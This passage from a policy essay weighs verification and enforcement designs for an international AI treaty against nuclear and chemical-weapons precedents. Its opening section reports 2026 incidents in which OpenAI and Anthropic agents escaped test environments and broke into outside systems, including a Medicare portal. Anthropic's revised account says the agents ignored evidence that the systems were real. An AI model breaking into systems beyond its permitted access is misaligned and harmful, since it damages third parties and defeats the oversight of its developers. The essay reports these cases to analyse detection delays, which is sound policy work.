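No one has yet accused a state of breaking an AI treaty, so the nearest evidence for premise 3 comes from accidents at AI companies. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that their AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, had broken into other organizations' computers during tests and training.

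OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By the next day staff had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. They began notifying the victims on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The two victims they had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

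This was fast, but the account was incomplete and partly wrong. In August Anthropic found transcripts its search had missed, including one of a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July it had mainly blamed a faulty test setup, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September it withdrew this explanation. It now thought the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. It still could not identify a single root cause, and had given METR an initial eight weeks for an independent inquiry.

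Another case was still open 36 days after it was reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that on 4 August AISI reported unauthorized actions by a Claude model during one of AISI's own tests. Anthropic's September assessment did not yet cover the case.

OpenAI took longer to tell Australia about a break-in there. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance program, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff read it a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.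 The prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The prime minister later said the company had been constructive and open with the government since the breach came to light, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

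The European Commission has had powers to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of advanced models since 2 August. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to its AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc writes that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and that it might open a formal investigation that month or in January.

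| Step | Counted from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes its first account | Start of its search, 23 July | 7 days |
| Anthropic publishes its revised assessment | Start of its search, 23 July | 48 days |
| OpenAI records the Medicare breach | The breach, 19 June | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells Services Australia | The breach, 19 June | 83 days |
| European Commission opens a formal investigation | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | Not yet after 138 days |

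The technical work took weeks where the developer cooperated and had kept its records. Premise 3 is therefore too pessimistic about willing parties, as the quick end of Syria's case also suggests. But cooperation did not ensure fast detection or prompt notice. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and started looking only because a competitor had disclosed one. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia, and no inspector was in a position to find out sooner.

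Anthropic had full transcripts of what its models did and wrote, but it still made mistakes about why they had done it and later changed its mind. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty if a rule depended on the purpose of a training run. A rule based on the number of operations would be easier to apply, because inspectors would not need to know why the developer wanted the model.

Doubts about jurisdiction slowed the European inquiry, or at least made its outcome less certain. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing, so lawyers dispute whether the Commission can act on them. The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organization based in the EU. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid the dispute over testing by covering models before release. If they copied the research exemption, a state could describe almost any forbidden training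 run as research.

These incidents are weak evidence of how a hostile state would behave, because neither company denied the break-ins and both had customers and regulators to reassure. The main causes of delay in the nuclear cases were refused access and reluctant governments. Neither has anything to do with uranium, so both would probably recur under an AI agreement. The United States and China, which have most of the chips, could each veto a Security Council resolution against themselves, so they would also have the most power to prolong a dispute.

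### Evidence that lasts and evidence that doesn't

The IAEA could find evidence even after long delays, because uranium particles last for decades. Inspectors were still finding them in Syria in 2024, and in Iran even at sites the government had tried to clean.

An operator can delete a computer log in seconds. Anthropic could investigate a January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts. A violator would keep no incriminating records, or would keep false ones. Missing logs wouldn't prove guilt, since many honest operators delete old ones to save space. Copies might survive in a backup or with a cloud provider, but inspectors couldn't count on this.

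The physical signs of a large run are much harder to hide. A chip such as the H100 draws about 700 watts, so 50,000 of them need 35 megawatts before cooling. The power company will notice a load of that size, and satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment. But electricity use shows only that the chips were busy, since a developer training a forbidden model and a weather service running a long simulation could use similar amounts.

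Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit to monitor the chips more directly. An auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The test would protect commercial secrets because it would show only whether a chip was in use. As with the electricity bill, the auditor would still have to find out what the chip was being used for.

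Smaller clusters are easier to conceal. Gomes reports that US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Using 40 percent of their capacity, they could do 10^25 operations in 58 days and would need only 3.5 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary data center. Chips and power are therefore good evidence against a violator in a hurry, but weaker evidence if the violator is willing to run a smaller cluster for longer.

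A slow nuclear investigation can still reach the truth, but a slow AI investigation might never do so, because evidence of a violation would be strongest during the run and would deteriorate quickly afterward. If an AI inspectorate had to wait 16 years for access, as the IAEA did at three Syrian sites, it would probably find replaced hardware and no logs.

### The case for the nuclear model, and the doubts about it

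Many proposals for an AI agreement nevertheless start from the IAEA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above an agreed size. It cites the NPT, the IAEA and the treaty against chemical weapons as proof that states can govern dangerous technologies through law, verification and cooperation.

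IAEA inspections are a better model for an AI agreement than the agency's long investigations suggest. A one-month detection goal is too slow for plutonium metal, but it suits many large training runs. If inspectors visited every 30 days, a 29-day run would have a 97 percent chance of overlapping with a visit, and a 290-day run would overlap with at least nine. If inspectors could recognize a forbidden run when they saw it, routine visits like the IAEA's would often catch it in time.

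Al Ramiah and colleagues also rely less on quick findings than the IAEA does. They want chips with built-in caps that would block a forbidden run before it started, and they would use audits mainly to find what the caps missed. If the caps worked, a slow Board would do much less harm. But they acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use.

The size of the limit matters too. Figures that regulators often cite include a threshold of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster's capacity and a ceiling of 10^25 operations for a single run. A cluster at that threshold, about 100,000 H100 chips, could reach the ceiling in 2.9 days. A monthly visit would have about a 10 percent chance of catching such a run, so enforcing the ceiling alongside that threshold would require continuous monitoring of the largest clusters.

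Belfield, who also favors an IAEA for AI, assumed in 2024 that the most capable models would need ever more compute, so that only a few very large companies could train them, at huge and visible sites. He wrote that his proposals would be much less motivating if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training over many sites. The first has at least partly happened, since developers keep needing less compute for the same capability. His case still holds for the largest training runs, but those now produce a smaller share of the dangerous models.

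Gomes wants an international body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA. He argues that rules based on training compute work well for the companies that train the largest models but do little to control smaller models already in circulation, which people can download and modify. This is a strong objection to an agreement that only counted computing operations. It is weaker against one that aimed only to delay the next generation of models, because people cannot download those models yet.

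### An unexplained 60 days

A hypothetical case shows how the steps would add up. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 operations. A member state has declared a cluster of 50,000 chips and says it uses them to run existing models for customers. Inspectors visit every 30 days, the state reports each month's electricity use within 30 days of the month's end, and the later steps follow IAEA practice. On 1 March the cluster starts running at full load and continues for 60 days.

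If the chips were training a model and used 40 percent of their capacity, they did

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds = 1.04 × 10^26 operations,

which is just over the limit. At 35 percent they did 0.91 × 10^26, and the state broke no rule.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The run begins. |
| 15 | 16 March | On a routine visit, inspectors see that the chips are busy. The operator says that demand is high. |
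| 45 | 15 April | The next visit finds the same. |
| 60 | 30 April | The run ends. The report for March arrives and shows a constant load day and night, which is unusual for customer traffic. Inspectors record an anomaly. |
| 75 | 15 May | Inspectors recount the chips, read the meters and ask for the logs. The operator says that it ran a climate simulation and that it deletes logs after 14 days. |
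| 90 | 30 May | The report for April confirms the full 60 days. |
| 135 | 14 July | The inspectorate sends its formal statement, 60 days after the May visit. The question remains unresolved. |
| 177 | 25 August | The governing board meets after a wait of six weeks, the average for the IAEA's Board. |

The board could vote that day if it had a rule like the IAEA's paragraph 19, which covers cases where inspectors are unable to verify compliance. Its finding would come 117 days after the run ended, and if the run had produced a model, the state could have copied it long before then. If members wanted to give the state another chance, they might wait three months for the next meeting. At the pace of the North Korean case, counted from the anomaly, the finding would come on day 371.

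The board might also be wrong, because a climate simulation could have kept the chips just as busy. Without the logs, nobody could tell whether the cluster had trained a model, let alone whether it had used 35 or 40 percent of its capacity.

The outcome changes if inspectors question the constant load on their first visit and the state hands over its logs at once. If they then work as fast as Anthropic did in July, they would have a first account after seven days, on day 22, with 38 days of the run left. A fuller assessment at the same pace would take 48 days and arrive on day 63, three days after the run ended. To stop the run, the board would have to act on the first account, before inspectors had ruled out an innocent explanation.

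## Fixed deadlines, early limits and provisional halts

Acting before an investigation ends is one way to meet the time condition, under which detection, resolution, decision and response must together take less time than the violator needs. Negotiators could also speed up the steps or make the violator's work take longer. These remedies have precedents in older agreements, and researchers have proposed versions for AI:

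| Change to the time condition | Precedent | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Quicker detection | IAEA cameras and seals | Continuous monitoring of declared data centers |
| Quicker resolution | Deadlines for access to suspected sites | Answers within five days, access within 24 hours |
| Action before resolution | UN sanctions that return after 30 days | Switching chips off while a question is open |
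| Longer production time | Limits on Iran's centrifuges and uranium | Low training limits, caps on unmonitored chips |

### Watching data centers continuously

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to threaten human survival. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids large training runs, and a technical body coordinates the inspections.

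Inspectors would monitor declared data centers continuously, with cameras, meters for power and heat, and people on site. Scher and colleagues point out that the US nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. In the 60-day case, inspectors first saw the busy chips on day 15, so continuous monitoring would have saved about two weeks.

But cameras and meters would not have shown what the chips were doing. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting:

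1. The operator keeps a register of the jobs its chips run.
2. Inspectors rerun parts of those jobs in a data center that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
3. They compare the chip-hours they have verified with the total available.
4. The site passes if the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden run.

The unexplained share of chip-hours has to be very small. Suppose inspectors can explain 95 percent of the chip-hours at a cluster of 50,000 chips, leaving the equivalent of 2,500 chips unexplained. At 40 percent of capacity, as in the earlier examples, those chips could do about 3 × 10^25 operations in a year. That is below a limit of 10^26 but three times a limit of 10^25.

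Rerunning a job is impossible if the operator has deleted the records, as the operator in the 60-day case said it had. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the models. Cost would therefore be a poor reason to delete records, and an agreement could require operators to keep them. Privacy is a stronger objection, since the data might include medical files or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could store their own data, or that inspectors could, without seeing the contents, choose a small random sample for the operator to keep.

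Developers would also worry that inspectors might steal their models. In the scheme Baker and colleagues prefer, inspectors would use automated tests and learn only whether a job complied. That might satisfy developers, but the two governments would first have to trust the computers that ran the tests. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult, and expect most of the verification methods they reviewed to need years of development.

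Baker and colleagues estimate that checking several times as often to speed up detection would cost roughly several times as much. They doubt that saving a few hours on detection would be worthwhile if governments then spent days asking for clarification.

### The 24-day process in the Iran deal

The 2015 Iran deal set deadlines for inspecting places that Iran had not declared. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, includes the procedure in an annex:

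1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation.
2. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the IAEA asks in writing for access.
3. Iran and the IAEA have 14 days from that request to agree on access or on some other way to settle the concern.
4. If they fail, the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's eight participants, has 7 days to advise on what Iran should do. Five votes are enough.
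5. Iran has 3 days to carry this out.

The 24 days start with the written request for access. The step before that, when the IAEA asks Iran for an explanation, has no deadline, so Iran could still have spent months on partial explanations unless the IAEA stopped waiting and requested access.

The voting rule improved on the Security Council's because no member had a veto. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China by five to three. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the Europeans had only four votes and would have needed Russia or China for a fifth.

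Critics thought 24 days was too long. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts the process with the "anytime/anywhere" access that the deal's April 2015 outline had seemed to promise. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the deal, defended the process, arguing that no other international agreement gave the IAEA a similar way to force access. It added that Iran's continued refusal after a decision by the Commission would itself be a violation.

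Which side was right depends on what Iran might have been hiding. Uranium particles would probably have survived a 24-day cleanup, just as particles survived the cleanup at Kalaye Electric. But computer studies of a weapon would leave no particles, and Iran could have moved the files in an afternoon. An AI inspectorate would usually be looking for evidence more like those files.

There is no public record of the IAEA ever starting the 24-day process. In January 2020 it asked to visit two of the sites in its investigation of uranium traces, but it made the request under the additional protocol. Iran agreed only in late August, seven months later. The 24-day process was available throughout, but by then the remaining participants were trying to preserve the deal and were reluctant to risk a confrontation.

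### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much faster procedure, called a challenge inspection:

1. Any member can request an inspection of any place in another member's territory.
2. The convention's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop it. This takes a three-quarters majority, which must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
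3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It has no right to refuse.
4. It must let the team into the site within 108 hours of arrival. In the meantime, inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.
5. The team has up to 84 hours inside, unless both sides agree to extend this.

These steps take at most 204 hours, or eight and a half days, from the minimum notice to the end of the inspection. The accused state can protect secrets by covering equipment, switching off computers or limiting which rooms the team enters. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding anything forbidden. If the request was abusive, the Council can consider making the accuser pay for the inspection.

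Baker and colleagues note that nobody has ever conducted a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser that finds nothing is embarrassed and may face a challenge in return, so governments have preferred to ask questions instead. The convention gives a state ten days to answer. In October 2021, 45 countries used this rule to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied on time, but largely with questions of its own.

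The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has similar deadlines. It is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states and lacks nine of those ratifications, including those of the United States, China and Russia. If a member suspected a secret nuclear test, it could request an inspection. The accused state would have 72 hours to explain the event. The treaty's Executive Council would decide within 96 hours of the request, and inspectors would arrive within six days. Approval would need the votes of 30 of the Council's 51 members. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometers for 60 days, and for up to 70 more with the Council's approval.

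The negotiators chose these short deadlines because evidence of an underground explosion fades quickly. Aftershocks soon die away. The explosion can also leak xenon-133, a radioactive gas that loses half its strength about every five days, so only about 4 percent would remain after 24 days. Evidence of an AI training run could disappear even faster, so in this respect the test ban treaty is a closer model for an AI agreement than nuclear safeguards are. But inspectors have only practiced the treaty's inspection procedure, most extensively in Jordan in 2014.

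Scher and colleagues based their AI version on the chemical weapons rules but shortened the deadlines. A state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the coalition's Executive Council then calls for a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, other members may watch the site and search anyone leaving.

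| Procedure | Time limit | What it takes to go ahead | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | 24 days from the request for access | Five of eight votes, if Iran and the IAEA disagree | No known use |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 5 days from minimum notice to access | Nothing, unless three-quarters vote to stop it | Never used |
| Test ban treaty | 6 days from the request to arrival | 30 of 51 votes | Exercises only |
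| Draft AI treaty | 24 hours from approval to access | Agreement of every Council member | Draft only |

The third column shows the weakness of the AI version. The Council would at first consist of the United States and China and must decide by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centers. The draft also sets no deadline for the Council's decision. Scher and colleagues reply that the design reflects who holds power. They would also give both countries all the data that the technical body collects, so each could investigate the other independently. That would help a government reach its own conclusion, but it would not give inspectors access to a data center.

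The chemical weapons rule would remove the veto but let more malicious requests through. Scher and colleagues' limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year would reduce the harm. If each inspection took the full 84 hours that the chemical weapons rules allow, inspectors would be in a country for at most 70 days a year. Combining the two rules might work better than using either alone, but both governments would have to give up a protection that neither has been willing to give up in the Security Council.

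Scher and colleagues' draft also requires members to assume that any unauthorized training above the limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. This would avoid a slow argument, because inspectors would not have to establish why a developer had trained a model.

### A date for the final answer

Negotiators can also set a date for ending an investigation, as they did for the allegations that Iran had studied how to build a weapon. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* (2015) describes a road map from July of that year. It required Iran and the IAEA to finish work on all questions by 15 October, and the Director General to present a final assessment by 15 December. The IAEA kept to the schedule and the Board closed the matter, after nearly four years in which the inquiry had made little progress.

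Iran had a strong reason to cooperate because sanctions were close to being lifted. The deadline also forced the IAEA to state its conclusions on the evidence it had. But the uranium traces found in 2019 and 2020 showed how much was still unknown when the Board closed the file. Inspectors working to a fixed deadline need a third possible finding besides guilty and cleared, such as "unable to verify". Otherwise, a state can be cleared by waiting for the deadline.

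### Sanctions that return by default

The negotiators of the Iran deal expected Russia or China to veto any new sanctions, so they arranged the vote the other way round. The Security Council lifted its old sanctions in January 2016 on the condition that they could return as follows:

1. A participant notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within 10 days, the Council's president must.
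3. If the Council doesn't adopt the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight, Greenwich Mean Time, after the thirtieth day.

A veto could therefore block only the resolution that would prevent sanctions on Iran. The notifying state did not have to prove its case to the Council, and it could call off the process if Iran resolved the problem in time.

Before using the clause, a participant was supposed to go through the deal's own dispute procedure. This gave the Joint Commission 15 days, foreign ministers or an advisory board another 15, and the Commission a final 5. If an access dispute went through every stage without extensions, sanctions would return after

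24 + 35 + 30 = 89 days.

That would fit easily within the one-year breakout time the deal was meant to ensure, but it would have been too slow for the two to three months Iran needed before the deal. If a violator had a cluster of AI chips, the same timeline would be fast enough to catch a 290-day training run but not a 29-day one.

The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. A rule that gives one state so much power therefore needs to specify exactly which states have it.

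Britain, France and Germany used the clause on 28 August 2025. They had offered to delay doing so if Iran returned to talks, let inspectors in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision for six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions came back at the end of 27 September.

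The clause worked as intended, but the three governments waited a long time to use it. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and the governments opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. They used the clause 51 days before the resolution was due to expire, and that deadline probably influenced their decision more than anything Iran did that summer.

The sanctions also failed to get inspectors access to the uranium, which was still unchecked in December 2026. Russia and China argued that the three governments had not followed the dispute procedure properly, and refused to recognize the sanctions. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. A default rule can keep a veto in the Council from blocking a measure, but it can't make the countries that would have vetoed the measure enforce it.

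An AI agreement could use the same device with a penalty that depends on fewer countries. Belfield proposes that only states with certified AI regulation should be able to import advanced chips. If the certificate lapsed unless inspectors renewed it, chip shipments to a state that left a question unanswered would stop without a vote. This would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, or on a state that had already bought enough of them.

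### Switching chips off while a question is open

A provisional halt would stop the suspected run, whereas sanctions punish a state while its chips keep running. Baker and colleagues place a halt near the end of a series of escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive methods, such as reading the developer's code. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters until they had finished investigating.

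Scher and colleagues would make this the normal rule. If the technical body couldn't verify that chips were complying, their operator would have to power them off, and inspectors would have to confirm that they stayed off. When the IAEA Board finds that the agency can't verify that no material was diverted, the finding leads only to a report, but under this proposal the same doubt would stop the activity. Deleting logs would hurt the operator, because it couldn't restart its chips until it had explained what they had been doing.

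The technology to halt an AI job quickly already exists. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. However, OpenAI was ordering halts on its own computers. Nobody has tested whether a government would obey a similar order from foreign inspectors, and the IAEA's experience suggests that some would not.

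Designers could build the halt into the chips so that it would not depend on compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that automatically shuts down a cluster when it exceeds a threshold. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several countries to keep working, though their draft does not include them. With such chips, a state that stopped cooperating would lose the use of its chips when the approval ran out, much as Iran lost its sanctions relief.

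This would also let a rival order halts for unrelated reasons. If the United States could disable Chinese data centers, it might do so in a crisis that had nothing to do with AI. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But the accused state could block a halt if it were one of those parties, and it may refuse to install the chips if it weren't. A possible compromise is to let technical tests, but not accusations alone, trigger a short halt, and to require a wider vote to extend it.

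### The cost of false alarms

A halt that follows automatically from a failed test will sometimes shut down an honest site. Suppose inspectors test 50 data centers every month, and each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. That gives

50 × 12 × 0.05 = 30 false alarms a year.

If each leads to a 30-day halt, the sites lose 900 days of operation out of 50 × 365 = 18,250, or about 4.9 percent. The loss depends heavily on the design:

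| Rule for halting | False halts per year | Site-days lost | Share of operating time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed test at a 5% rate, 30-day halt | 30 | 900 | 4.9% |
| One failed test at a 5% rate, 7-day halt | 30 | 210 | 1.2% |
| One failed test at a 1% rate, 30-day halt | 6 | 180 | 1.0% |
| Two failed tests at a 5% rate, 30-day halt | 1.5 | 45 | 0.2% |

The last row assumes that the two tests make independent errors. Requiring both tests to reveal a violation would miss more violators. If each test has a 90 percent chance of revealing a forbidden run, the chance that both do is 81 percent.

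The cost would fall unevenly, because under the first rule nearly half the honest sites would face at least one halt in a given year and the rest would face none. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one estimate, 30 days without a cluster of 50,000 chips would cost $72 million. If all 50 sites were that size, the total would be about $2.2 billion a year. The coalition could compensate operators, which would also give its members a reason to improve the tests. Paying operators would do less to help a hospital or bank whose AI service had stopped.

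Inspectors might avoid much of this harm by slowing the connections between chips instead of cutting their power. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of chips can run a finished model with little outside contact. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to the rest of the data center. They think operators could do this with minor changes to present technology. Customers could keep using existing models while large-scale training became impractical. The method would fail if developers learned to train over slow connections, so the draft treaty also forbids research into that.

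Halts are most useful during training. Once a model is finished, someone may already have copied the weights.

### Limits far below the danger

The remaining approach is to forbid a step that a violator must take long before reaching the dangerous capability. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. They would also ban further training of more than 10^23 operations on models that predate the agreement. These limits are strict enough to have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

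Suppose the feared capability needs 10^26 operations. A cluster of 50,000 chips, running at 40 percent of capacity, would take 58 days to perform them, but it would cross a limit of 10^24 after 14 hours. If inspectors noticed at once, they would have 57 days left. The draft's deadlines for an explanation and an inspection take up about six of those days. If the Council needed two weeks to decide, governments would still have more than five weeks to respond, whereas a limit of 10^26 would leave them no time.

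The benefit depends on the size of the cluster. With a million chips, the same run would take less than three days, so it would end before the accused state had to explain itself. The largest sites therefore need advance approval or built-in controls as well as an early limit on training.

More efficient training methods would gradually use up the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after 4.2 years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 10^26. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, that point would come after 2.6 years.

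One answer is to keep lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise it whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before, and that they keep a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. In the draft treaty, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so a veto could delay a tighter limit but could not stop the head from imposing one temporarily.

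Scher and colleagues also want to slow improvements in training efficiency by restricting research into them. They admit that this is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that without it even ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Their argument is sound if the aim is to hold AI capabilities still for decades. An agreement meant to gain only a few years could probably rely on revising the limits instead.

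A training limit can't prevent a capability that finished models already have. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments needed to act before anyone trained a dangerous model, because afterward they would also have to control how people used models. Developers may have trained the first model with dangerous hacking capabilities in 2026.

### Chips outside the monitored sites

All these measures depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. The draft treaty requires members to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24.

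The cap would greatly lengthen production time for anyone who obeyed it, but a violator could try to link many small groups of chips. A hundred groups working together without loss of speed could reach 10^24 operations in about a week, though 10^26 would still take two years. The draft counts chips in different places as one cluster if the connections between them are fast enough, but inspectors would have to find those connections.

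Smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and think sites with 10,000 would probably be easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think groups below 100 could be quite difficult. Their cap of 16 is therefore well below the level they are confident anyone could enforce.

Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Inspectors could record each new chip and check where it went. Older chips are the main gap, because many changed hands before anyone kept such a register. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and dismantling the factories. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild, by far the longest production time of any proposal. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of today's AI, and because they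 thought inspectors could track the chips well enough.

People may be a better source of information than satellites. A large secret project would need hundreds of employees, any of whom might report it. The draft treaty promises those who do asylum and protection from retaliation. Baker and colleagues worry that a government could watch its staff too closely for anyone to send a message. They suggest that each state regularly send relevant employees to a building the inspectors control, for private visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell which of them had talked. A government could still choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little.

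A state might also refuse openly. The draft allows members to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centers, and commits the others not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this in advance makes the threat more credible. The threat might deter a small country, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could count on the other to keep a promise not to retaliate.
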